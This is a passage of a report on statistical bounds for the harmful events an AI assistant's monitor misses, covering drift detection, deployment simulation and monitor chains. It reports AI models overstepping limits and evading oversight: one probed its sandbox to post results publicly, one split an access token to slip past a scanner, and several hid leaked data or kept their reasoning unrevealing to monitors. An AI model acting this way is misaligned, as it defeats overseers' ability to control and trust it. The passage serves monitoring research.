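They tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits, looking for a 10% rise in errors. Of the distortions they applied to the images, only shifting the digit consistently raised an alarm, although it looked like the mildest to a person. In a second test, with photographs, only the densest of three levels of fog did consistent harm. A test for any change could justifiably have raised an alarm in all these cases.

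*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep conformal martingales from raising alarms over harmless changes. It runs two martingales at once, one of which tracks only the inputs. When that one detects a change, the other starts reweighting the old examples to match the new inputs, as in reweighted calibration, and raises an alarm only if the reweighted examples still don't fit the new data.

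The pair also helps identify what changed. If both detect a change, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to correct. If only the second does, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

When Prinster and colleagues changed data from a medical spending survey in a way that made the predictions no less reliable, a standard martingale raised an alarm and WATCH didn't. In tests on photographs, WATCH raised an alarm only at the most severe level of brightness change, while the standard martingale raised one even at the mildest.

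They also compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests on harmful changes. The table gives the average number of labelled observations between the change and the alarm. The "lifetime" tests allow at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The "run length" tests are designed, like CUSUM, to react to recent changes, and they allow one false alarm per 20,000 observations on average.

| Dataset | WATCH, lifetime | Podkopaev and Ramdas, lifetime | WATCH, run length | Podkopaev and Ramdas, run length |
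|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times faster in the lifetime comparison, but most of that advantage disappeared in the run-length comparison. The two papers also tested different conditions. Prinster and colleagues gave their martingales a reference set from before the change, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's most damaging examples involved slow drift or no earlier data. Attackers who gradually learn to evade a monitor would cause slow drift.

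WATCH's guarantee is also narrower than the paper first claimed. Prinster and colleagues corrected their main theorem, which had left out a condition on how new data may depend on the order of earlier data. They report that the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

### Six harmful events per million

All these experiments involve changes that affect a large share of the data. Suppose that last month reviewers confirmed 40 harmful events and the invented assistant's monitor missed another 20. That makes 60 harmful events in 10 million sessions, or 6 per million. All 60 could change completely while the other 9,999,940 sessions stayed the same.

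Take any ordinary statistic, such as the average length of a session, and suppose the change moves each harmful session by three standard deviations. The average over all traffic then moves by

**δ = 0.000006 × 3 = 0.000018 standard deviations**

An e-process that raises an alarm when it reaches 20 needs about 2 × ln 20 / δ² sessions to detect this, which is about 18 billion. At 10 million sessions a month, that would take about 150 years.

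A conformal martingale does no better, because with the bet above even the strangest possible session multiplies its wealth by only 1.5, and harmful sessions are about 167,000 ordinary sessions apart.

Detection is much faster if the new harmful sessions get scores that ordinary sessions rarely get. The developer can then count the sessions with those scores and bet that the count has risen by 6 per million.

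| Share of ordinary sessions in that score range | Sessions until an alarm, on average | Time for the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 170 million | 17 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 million | 6 days |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 | 1 to 2 days |

These figures assume that the developer chose the right range in advance and that ordinary traffic in it stays constant. At 1 in 1,000, a 0.6% rise in the range's ordinary sessions would look the same as the 6 harmful sessions.

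Rare scores are usually high. The invented assistant's monitor flags 1 session in 1,000, so harmful events in the rarest score range probably trigger it anyway. A score-based drift detector would be most useful for indirectly worded requests, but those can get low scores, which are the most common scores among ordinary sessions.

Other label-free methods are also too imprecise. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use shift detectors to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled images, typically to within 1 to 10 percentage points. An error of one percentage point corresponds to 100,000 of the assistant's monthly sessions.

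### What confirmed catches can reveal

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) studies how to detect a change in class proportions alone, without labels. Reviewers' verdicts on flagged sessions already give the developer some labels. If the base rate doubled and nothing else changed, the assistant's flags would rise only from 10,000 to about 10,040 a month, and an e-process that counted flags would take about three years to detect the change. Confirmed events would rise from 40 to 80 a month, which the same kind of test would detect in about a week.

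A change in the confirmed count doesn't show whether the base rate or the catch rate moved. If every attacker switched to requests the monitor can't recognise, confirmed events would drop to zero and the developer would notice within days, but they would also drop to zero if the attackers gave up. If the old attackers carried on as before and new ones arrived with requests the monitor can't recognise, the count would stay at 40 while misses rose.

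### Estimating errors with few labels or none

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaced the labels in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with a second model's predictions of the first model's errors. These predictions were often poor, so the researchers used them only to sort cases into likely large and likely small errors, and tracked the share of cases with likely large errors.

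In tests with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the shifts that a version with true labels detected, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead detected 67% of those shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. On American census data, where the shifts came from real differences between states and years, the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts.

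Its false-alarm guarantee assumes that cases that wrongly look like large errors don't become more common after release. For a monitor, the second model would have to predict which harmful events the monitor misses. If both models rely on blunt wording to recognize harm, a switch to indirect requests would make the monitor miss more without changing the predicted error.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many labels from a model, using the true ones to correct the model's bias, as in prediction-powered inference. In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled examples.

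On images with increasing noise, the true average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only true labels raised one at about step 800. A method without labels never raised one. In a test with a language model answering exam questions, error passed the limit at step 280, and the first two methods raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530. A better labelling model led to earlier alarms, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with 509 with a small open model.

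The improvement is modest, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of these tests. The method would work poorly on an error rate counted per session, because misses are so rare. If misses doubled from 2 to 4 per million sessions, a test using randomly chosen sessions would need about 4 million human labels to detect the increase.

Model labels can't reduce this to a few thousand, because the bound has a minimum margin of error. Under the formula in GLIDE's guide, with a 5% false-alarm allowance, the margin after *t* batches is at least about 4.5/*t*, even if the estimates never vary. The developer would therefore need more than 2 million batches to detect a rise of 2 per million.

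Tracking the miss rate among sessions already known to be harmful takes far fewer labels: about 25 are enough to detect a rise from 5% to 20%. Test attacks can supply those labels, but then the test detects only changes in how the monitor handles such attacks and can't detect that real attackers have switched to other methods.

### Acting on an upper bound

The tests so far raise an alarm only when a lower bound on the error rate is too high. Until then, the system keeps running, even if nobody has collected enough labels to know how it is doing. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, reverse this. Their system, Drift2Act, buys labels for a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the current error rate:

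**upper bound = error rate in the sample + margin for uncertainty**

If the bound is within the limit, the system runs normally and may make adjustments that take few resources. Otherwise, it sends cases to a fallback, such as human review, and schedules either retraining or a rollback to an earlier version of the model. Too few labels widen the margin and so trigger the fallback.

Drift2Act still uses label-free signals, including the MMD, but mainly to decide when to buy more labels and which adjustment to make. A misleading signal can waste money or delay a repair, but it doesn't invalidate the bound, because the bound depends on random sampling.

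Lamaakal and colleagues tested it on three image streams, with an error limit of 20% and labels that arrived 50 steps late. The table gives the number of safety violations and, in brackets, the total cost in the paper's own units.

| Method | Hospital images | Drawings and photographs | Artificial drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms without any response | 46 (3.2) | 63 (4.1) | 52 (2.6) |
| Constant adaptation | 3 (58.0) | 6 (64.0) | 4 (52.0) |
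| Drift2Act without the upper bound | 7 (18.7) | 11 (22.5) | 8 (16.8) |
| Drift2Act | 0 (24.6) | 1 (29.8) | 0 (21.2) |

The improvement came from stopping normal operation when the evidence was insufficient, not from faster detection. On the hospital images, Drift2Act took 20 steps to detect drift, compared with 19 for the version without the upper bound.

Checking a limit on rare harm takes many more labels than the few needed for a 20% limit. For example, under Drift2Act's rule with a limit of about 60 missed events a month, the invented assistant's developer would have to audit 5% of the unflagged sessions every month and restrict the service whenever the audit found anything harmful.

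### What silence supports

The guarantees on false alarms only limit how often a detector raises an alarm when nothing relevant has changed. A detector that never raises an alarm satisfies all of them, so meeting them doesn't show that a detector will catch a relevant change.

The absence of an alarm is evidence only against changes that the detector would probably have found. Suppose the developer runs the betting test on 100 fresh, independent test attacks and wealth never reaches 20, so there is no alarm. If the miss rate on such attacks were 20%, the test would have raised an alarm with probability at least 97%, so this result is strong evidence that the rate is lower than 20%. It is weak evidence against a rise to 10%, which takes about 145 attacks to detect on average.

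Suppose the developer compares the average session length over one month of traffic with its known earlier value, using a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance of an alarm would be 5.6% if all 60 harmful events had changed as described above, and 5% if nothing had changed. The absence of an alarm is therefore almost no evidence about whether the harmful events changed, even though the test used 10 million sessions.

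A developer can measure how well a detector notices changes by replaying old traffic with a known change added, such as 60 indirect test attacks in a month of sessions, and recording how often and how soon it raises an alarm. Without such a measurement, the developer can't cite the absence of an alarm in a safety case as evidence that an old catch rate still holds.

An alarm shows only that something changed. If it came from a test on all traffic, a new group of harmless users may have caused it, and the old miss rate may still be correct. The developer has to label recent harmful events or run new test attacks before deciding whether to reset the threshold. A developer that replaces the model knows when the change happened, so it can run those checks without waiting for an alarm.

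## Carrying an estimate over to a changed model

The developer chooses when to update a model, so it can compare the old and new models before users see the new one. But unlike gradual drift, an update can simultaneously change the base rate, the kinds of harmful event and the signals the monitor reads.

These changes can hide one another. For example, the invented assistant might have 60 harmful events in a month, of which its monitor catches 40. In a month after an update, there might be 80 events, of which the monitor catches only 20 because the new model explains less of what it is doing. Confirmed events would halve, making the new model look safer, even though missed events would triple from 20 to 60.

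### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecasts a new model's rate of misbehaviour. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
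2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, and have another model apply it to the responses. The share it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The new model writes only one response per conversation. In preliminary tests, simulating several didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

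Real conversations also make it harder for the model to tell that it is being tested. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. They froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

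One baseline used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparisons, both the simulation and this baseline applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the baseline in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 comparisons and the baseline in 16.

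Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. Some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, so forecasts can achieve a high correlation just by separating the common categories from the rare ones.

A simpler forecast is that each rate will stay the same as the last model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat this forecast overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change that much.

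The table shows some of the best and worst results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The rate was forecast to fall but instead tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about 3 here, and by no more than about 5 or 6 in any category.

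Twelve of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also too low to serve as safety ceilings, including every forecast that was wrong by a factor of more than 1.5. Multiplying all the forecasts by 4 would have produced a high enough ceiling in 19 of the 20 categories, but calculator hacking would still have exceeded its ceiling fivefold. The same multiplier might not work for the next model.

### Where the errors came from

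A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users' conversations have changed. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay openings from its own conversations after release. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

**forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on old openings / simulated rate on new openings) × (simulated rate on new openings / real rate)**

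The first factor on the right measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the effect of an unrealistic environment. If one is above 1 and the other is below 1, the two errors can cancel and make a forecast look accurate.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the simulated responses with different software from the live service's, and they have since corrected this.

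Before release, a developer can look for environment errors by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the simulated rate with the known real rate. For harassment, GPT-5.2 had a simulated rate of 37.6 per 100,000 and a real rate of 56.0. Scaling GPT-5.4's forecast by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to 54, closer to the real rate of 63.4. But the same method would have made the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing worse, lowering it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4.

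Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and online services. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. In a test on its coding agent Codex, a judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original transcript, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

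Outside reviewers can replay public conversations in place of a company's private ones, which they don't have. Forecasts made from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons.

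### New kinds of failure and the graders' mistakes

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. To work out what this excludes, they assumed that the audit finds any kind that appears at least 10 times and that at most 10 new kinds exist. Keeping the total chance of error to 5% leaves 0.5% for each kind. A kind expected to appear 20 times has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times, so the detection floor is

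**20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.003%**

In the invented assistant's traffic, a new kind of harmful event just below this floor could occur about 286 times a month, seven times the number of events its reviewers confirmed. A simulation of 100,000 responses would have a floor of 0.02%, or 2,000 events a month. The assumption that the audit finds every sufficiently common kind also has little support. The main evidence is that researchers established in retrospect that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

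Checking forecasts against real conversations doesn't reveal grading mistakes that affect both the forecast and the measured rate. If a grader misses half of all cases before and after release, both figures are half the true rate, so the forecast looks accurate. For some kinds of deception, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning. A new model that reveals less in that reasoning could therefore seem less deceptive, both in the simulation and in use, even if it deceives users more often.

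### What the old model's record is worth

The developer may also want to rely on its experience with the old model. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines what an assessor must believe before the old system's good record can support a claim about its replacement. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

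The assessor needs two beliefs: that the old system's failure rate was below some limit, and that the new system is no worse than the old one. Before anyone tests the new system,

**worst-case expected failure rate = 1 − (confidence in "no worse" − doubt about the old limit) × (1 − old limit)**

provided the confidence is greater than the doubt. For example, an assessor might be 99% sure that the old system failed at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The result is 11%, because in the worst case the new system fails every time whenever either belief is wrong.

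Tests without failures quickly rule out such extreme failure rates. Suppose the invented assistant's developer worries about one severe kind of harm. The developer is 99% sure that the old model caused this harm in at most 1 in a million sessions, and 90% sure that the new model is no worse. The table compares the worst-case expected rate with the 95% ceiling from the rule of three, which doesn't depend on the old model.

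| Clean sessions with the new model | Worst-case expected rate, using the old record | 95% ceiling, new record only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | None |
| 10,000 | 5.4 per million | 300 per million |
| 1 million | 1.04 per million | 3 per million |
| 10 million | 1.00 per million | 0.3 per million |

The two columns measure different things, since an expected rate is an average over the assessor's uncertainty, but the old record clearly helps most soon after the update. With these beliefs, no number of clean sessions can bring the expected rate below 1 per million, because the old model's rate might have been exactly at the limit and the new model might be exactly as good.

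To get below the limit, the assessor must state a probability that the old system was much better than the limit. Littlewood and colleagues suggest using the probability that it had no faults at all. If this probability and the confidence in "no worse" add up to more than 100%, enough clean tests can bring the expected rate as close to zero as the assessor likes. Such a probability is hard to justify for a language model, which may give a harmful answer after thousands of harmless ones.

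An assessor could instead specify a full probability distribution for the old system's failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues prove that using this distribution as the prior for the new system is too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 tests of the new system without a failure, this prior gives an expected rate of 0.9 in 100,000, while the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000.

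The borrowed prior is too optimistic. It puts some probability on high failure rates, which clean tests then exclude, but an improvement might have turned a poor system into a mediocre one. That system could pass the tests and still fail more often than the borrowed prior suggests.

Confidence that a changed model is no worse than the old one also needs evidence. Fixing a known fault may justify some confidence, but the repair can introduce another fault. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on this confidence in practice. In OpenAI's own data, GPT-5.4's real rate was higher than GPT-5.2's in 13 of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, though in some only slightly. Changes in what users asked may explain part of this, but a developer who assumed that the newer model was no worse would have been wrong in most categories.

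### Failures that earlier models were not persistent enough to cause

A record from an old model is least informative about failures that model couldn't produce. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model built to work for long periods. The company had asked it to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only on Slack. The model instead followed the public project's instructions to post results on GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on this step.

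A developer who replayed the earlier models' sessions could easily have missed this. Those sessions ended when the models met an obstacle, and simulating a single response wouldn't reproduce an hour of attempts. Williams and colleagues likewise caution that their results don't show that the method can handle sudden changes in models' abilities.

The long-running model also exposed a weakness in monitors that judge one action at a time. When a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. After such a change, the catch rate measured on single actions no longer describes the monitor in use.

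OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests, and reports that the model became safer in use as its results on them improved. These tests cover failures that had already happened. The company saw no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it did not publish the number of runs, so this result can't be used to calculate an upper limit on the rate of serious evasion.

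### When the new model reveals less

An update can also lower the catch rate of an unchanged monitor. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three kinds of monitor on tasks where the correct verdict is known. The scores combine the share of positive cases the monitor flags with the share of negative cases it clears.

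| What the monitor reads besides the task | Change from Sol to Astra |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and answers | Lower at most lengths of output |

Much of the loss came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when its reasoning was longer. The gain for monitors that read only actions and answers is partly luck. In one test, both models were told to leak confidential figures secretly. Astra usually put them in obvious coded comments, while Sol hid them more subtly, for example in the first letters of successive lines. A later model might be as subtle as Sol in its actions and reveal as little as Astra in its reasoning.

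Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When its chains of thought were about 1,000 tokens long, it followed instructions about their form or content 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's systems and hide it, Astra evaded monitors that read only its reasoning more often than Sol did. It almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that was designed for that test and read the whole run. But it sometimes kept OpenAI's production monitor from giving an incident the top priority, which alerts the security team at once.

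OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol overall. Deployment simulation supports the second point. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as severe misbehaviour.

However, the monitor judged those responses from the chain of thought, and Astra's revealed less. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. OpenAI doesn't report catch rates for this comparison, so we can't tell from the flags alone how much safer Astra is.

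Other tests suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. When OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets in very difficult hacking tasks, Sol attacked them in 55% of runs and Astra in none. In the simulation, the mix of misbehaviour also changed. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common even though total flags fell, so a catch rate averaged over the old mix may not apply to the new one.

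### What to measure again after an update

The parts of a catch-rate measurement that a developer can reuse depend on what the monitor reads.

| What the monitor reads | What the developer can reuse | What the developer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | The score of each request | Find out which requests the new model answers, and recalculate the catch rate on those |
| Answers and actions | The test tasks | Run the tasks on the new model and score the new transcripts |
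| Written reasoning | The test tasks | The same, with separate results for short or missing reasoning |
| Internal activity | The labelled conversations | Record the new model's activity on them, retrain the probe if necessary, and measure its catch rate on fresh test attacks |

The developer also has to recheck the threshold against the new scores. This requires harmful sessions from the new model, with enough of each kind to support a separate bound. Harmless sessions are easier to get because the developer can simulate responses to ordinary requests, then run the monitor on them to measure the new false alarm rate before release.

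Auditors, whether people or grading models, need retesting too. They may have relied on the old model's explanations, so the share of harmful sessions they recognise can fall along with the monitor's catch rate. The developer should test them on known harmful transcripts from the new model, some with the reasoning removed, before using their verdicts to measure anything else.

The developer must also measure the new model's chance of harm on each test query before making a tail forecast, because the old probabilities were measured on the old model. Drift alarms need a new reference period, or they will keep detecting the update itself.

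Some measurements can't be made until people use the new model. Deployment simulation can forecast how it will respond to old conversations, but not what users will ask once they discover what it can do. A random audit of unflagged sessions should therefore start on the day of release. If the developer gives the new model only 1% of the invented assistant's traffic at first, that is 100,000 sessions a month. Even if auditors read every one, made no mistakes and found nothing harmful, the 95% ceiling on the harmful rate would be 3 in 100,000, or up to 300 harmful events a month at full traffic.

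## Combining the estimates into a dated safety bound

A bound on next month's missed events needs an upper limit on harmful events, a lower limit on the catch rate and an allowance for change. Any of these can be wrong, so the developer has to work out how the chances of error add up.

### Sharing out the permitted error

If a claim depends on several confidence bounds, it is safe as long as all of them hold. The union bound limits the chance that at least one fails:

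**P(at least one bound fails) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ**

where αᵢ is the error rate of bound *i*. A developer who wants 95% confidence overall therefore has five percentage points of error to divide among the bounds. The rule holds however the errors are related, which is useful because one careless reviewer can spoil several estimates at once. Assuming independence would save almost nothing anyway. Two independent bounds at 97.5% would both hold 95.06% of the time, while the union bound guarantees 95%.

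The invented assistant's test-attack ceiling of 2.4 misses already splits a 5% chance of error evenly between two bounds. Expected catches are at most 54.5 and the catch rate is at least 95.7%, each with 97.5% confidence. The split can be uneven, but assigning one percentage point to the catches and four to the catch rate also gives a ceiling of 2.4 misses.

Splitting the error among only a few bounds raises each ceiling modestly. After *n* clean sessions, the ceiling on the event rate is 3/*n* with the full 5% error and 5.3/*n* with a tenth of it, so splitting the error equally among ten such bounds would less than double each ceiling.

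Each monthly renewal also adds a chance of error. If a developer issues a new 95% bound every month, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve is wrong could be as high as 60%. To be 95% confident in all twelve, the developer needs about 99.6% confidence in each, which divides the 5% permitted error equally among them. A developer who calculates a ceiling in two ways and reports the lower one must also divide the permitted error between the two calculations, because the lower ceiling is more likely to be too low.

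### Monitors that miss the same events

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful events, and either can raise the alarm. Multiplying the miss rates suggests that 1% of events escape both. The correct formula has a second term:

**joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))**

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the monitors' misses. With a correlation of only 0.1, the joint miss rate is 1.9%, nearly twice the product.

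Much larger correlations arise when both monitors often miss the same kind of event. Suppose each misses 2% of blunt requests and 82% of indirect ones, and a tenth of harmful requests are indirect. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind, both monitors miss 0.04% of blunt requests and 67% of indirect ones, or 6.8% of all harmful requests, so the second monitor removes only about a third of the first one's misses. If nothing is known about the correlation, the only guarantee is that the pair misses no more than the better monitor does alone.

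The developer can avoid the problem by testing the two monitors as a single system. Suppose each monitor misses 6 of the same 300 test attacks, and no attack escapes both. Each monitor's miss rate then has a ceiling of 3.9%. Multiplying the two ceilings would give a joint ceiling of 0.15%, but zero joint misses in 300 attacks supports a ceiling no lower than 1%. The absence of joint misses also doesn't show that the monitors are independent. Independent monitors that each miss 2% of attacks would produce an average of 0.12 joint misses in 300 attacks, but monitors with a much higher joint miss rate could easily produce none.

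The arithmetic is different when every monitor in a chain has to pass the alarm on. In OpenAI's system, as NDTV Profit describes it, probes screen activity first, a model reviews what they flag, and an agent investigates what the model finds suspicious. The chain catches a harmful event only if all three stages flag it. If each stage misses at most 10% of the harmful events it receives, the union bound limits the chain's total miss rate to 30%, however correlated the stages' misses are. Adding a second or third stage to such a chain reduces false alarms but increases misses.

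OpenAI's random review of 5% of the traffic the probes pass recovers few of the harmful events they miss. If the probes miss 10% of harmful events, the review sends 5% of those misses to the next stage, which lowers the first stage's miss rate to 9.5%. The review is mainly useful as an audit. OpenAI's frontier training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes, so a catch rate for the full chain wouldn't apply to them.

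Monitors are only one of several protections. OpenAI argues that if one layer fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. That is a good reason to have several layers, but it doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates, because a model capable enough to escape a sandbox may also be better at hiding the escape from a monitor.

### A ceiling of 1,900 or a ceiling of 2

For the invented assistant, the score-based audit of 25,000 unflagged sessions gives a ceiling of about 1,900 on last month's misses, and the test attacks give a ceiling of 2.4. Both calculations are correct, but the lower ceiling depends on the extra assumption that the monitor catches real harmful events at least as often as it catches test attacks.

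The table shows how much depends on that assumption. For the table, we assume that some harmful events are unlike any test attack, and that the monitor catches none of these but at least 95.7% of the rest.

| Share of harmful events that the monitor can't recognise | Floor on the overall catch rate | Ceiling on expected misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 77% | 17 |
| 50% | 48% | 59 |
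| 90% | 9.6% | 515 |
| 97% | 2.9% | 1,840 |

The audit can't rule out any of these rows, so 97% of the month's harmful events could have been invisible to the monitor. Running 3,000 more test attacks would make the first row more precise but wouldn't make the last row any less plausible.

The audit found one piece of evidence against the assumption. The auditors sampled one in ten of the sessions scoring just below the threshold, 5,000 in all, and judged two of them harmful. If the monitor missed only 2.4 events on average in the whole month's traffic, such a sample would contain two or more misses only about 1 time in 40. The developer can't use the lower ceiling until it has explained those two sessions.

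The auditors may have been wrong about both sessions. Suppose two specialists reread them and find them harmless. The test-attack ceiling then still holds, and the audit's ceiling remains about 1,900, because nearly all of it comes from the low-scoring sessions, where the auditors found nothing. If the specialists instead confirmed both findings, the developer would have good reason to think real events are harder to catch than its test attacks.

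### Allowing for next month

Both ceilings apply to the month that just ended. To extend the test-attack ceiling to the next month, the developer has to decide how much change it should cover.

Suppose it allows for 20% of next month's harmful events to be of a new kind that the monitor never catches. The floor on the overall catch rate then falls from 96.1% to 0.8 × 96.1%, or 77%. If the monitor still catches 40 events, there could be 52 in all. About 10 of the 12 misses would be of the new kind and the other 2 of familiar kinds. This assumes the new events add to the familiar ones. If they replaced some of them, there would be fewer catches and misses.

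If the number of attacks also doubles, so do the misses. The last column of the table uses the 97.5% bounds, because the 40 catches in one month could, by chance, be below the true monthly average.

| Next month | Floor on the catch rate | Expected misses, if 40 catches was an average month | Expected misses, allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 96% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 20% of harmful events are of a new, unrecognised kind | 77% | 12 | 17 |
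| The same, and attacks double | 77% | 24 | 33 |

The 20% and the doubling are choices, and no confidence level applies to them. A drift test can't supply them, because it detects a change only after the change has begun. The developer could base them on history, for example the largest monthly rise in confirmed events over the past two years. But that history would leave out any new kind of event that the monitor never caught.

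### The claim written out

Suppose the developer took its measurements in December 2026. Its claim could read:

> From 1 to 31 January 2027, the expected number of harmful sessions that the monitor misses is at most 33, with 95% confidence, if the assumptions below hold.

The assumptions are:

1. The monitor catches real harmful events of known kinds at least as often as it caught the test attacks.
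2. New kinds make up at most 20% of January's harmful events.
3. Harmful events of known kinds are at most twice as common as in December.
4. The 300 test attacks were independent of one another and new to the monitor, and December's 40 confirmed events came from unrelated users.
5. Reviewers judged the flagged sessions correctly.
6. The model, the monitor, its threshold and the review procedure stay the same.

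The claim lapses on 31 January, or earlier if any of the following happens:

- The developer changes the model, the monitor, the threshold or the way people review flags.
- Reviewers confirm more than 109 harmful events, which is twice the December ceiling on expected catches.
- A test on fresh attacks raises an alarm about the miss rate.
- Someone publishes a method for evading the monitor.
- A random audit of 5% of January's unflagged sessions finds five or more harmful ones.

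If the expected number of misses is 33 or fewer, the audit will trigger the last condition less than 3% of the time. With 200 misses in the month, it would find at least five 97% of the time, but with 60 misses, only 18% of the time. It would still reveal the worst failures of the first two assumptions, which no number of test attacks can do.

The claim is about an average, so the actual number of misses in January could be higher. If the average is 33, the count will exceed 43 about 4% of the time. By the union bound, the developer can be at least 90% confident that January's count will be no higher than 43. A miss in January counts towards this total even if nobody discovers it until June.

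### Doubt about the assumptions themselves

The 95% in this claim covers only sampling error. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that real attackers are better at evading the monitor than its testers. Adding that doubt to the 5% gives

**confidence in the claim ≥ 100% − 5% − 10% = 85%**

This is the union bound again, although it combines two kinds of probability. The 5% is how often the procedure errs when its assumptions are true, and the 10% is a judgement of how likely one of those assumptions is to be false. If the developer also puts 2% doubt on each of the other five assumptions, the combined confidence falls to 75%.

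More test attacks don't reduce the doubt about whether such attacks resemble real events. With enough of them, the developer could bring the 5% close to zero, but that doubt would still keep its confidence from rising above 90%, even if it had no other doubts.

An average shows how much the doubt can matter. Take the December ceilings as certain, so that expected misses are 2.4 if the test attacks are hard enough and up to 1,900 if they aren't. With 10% doubt, the worst-case average is

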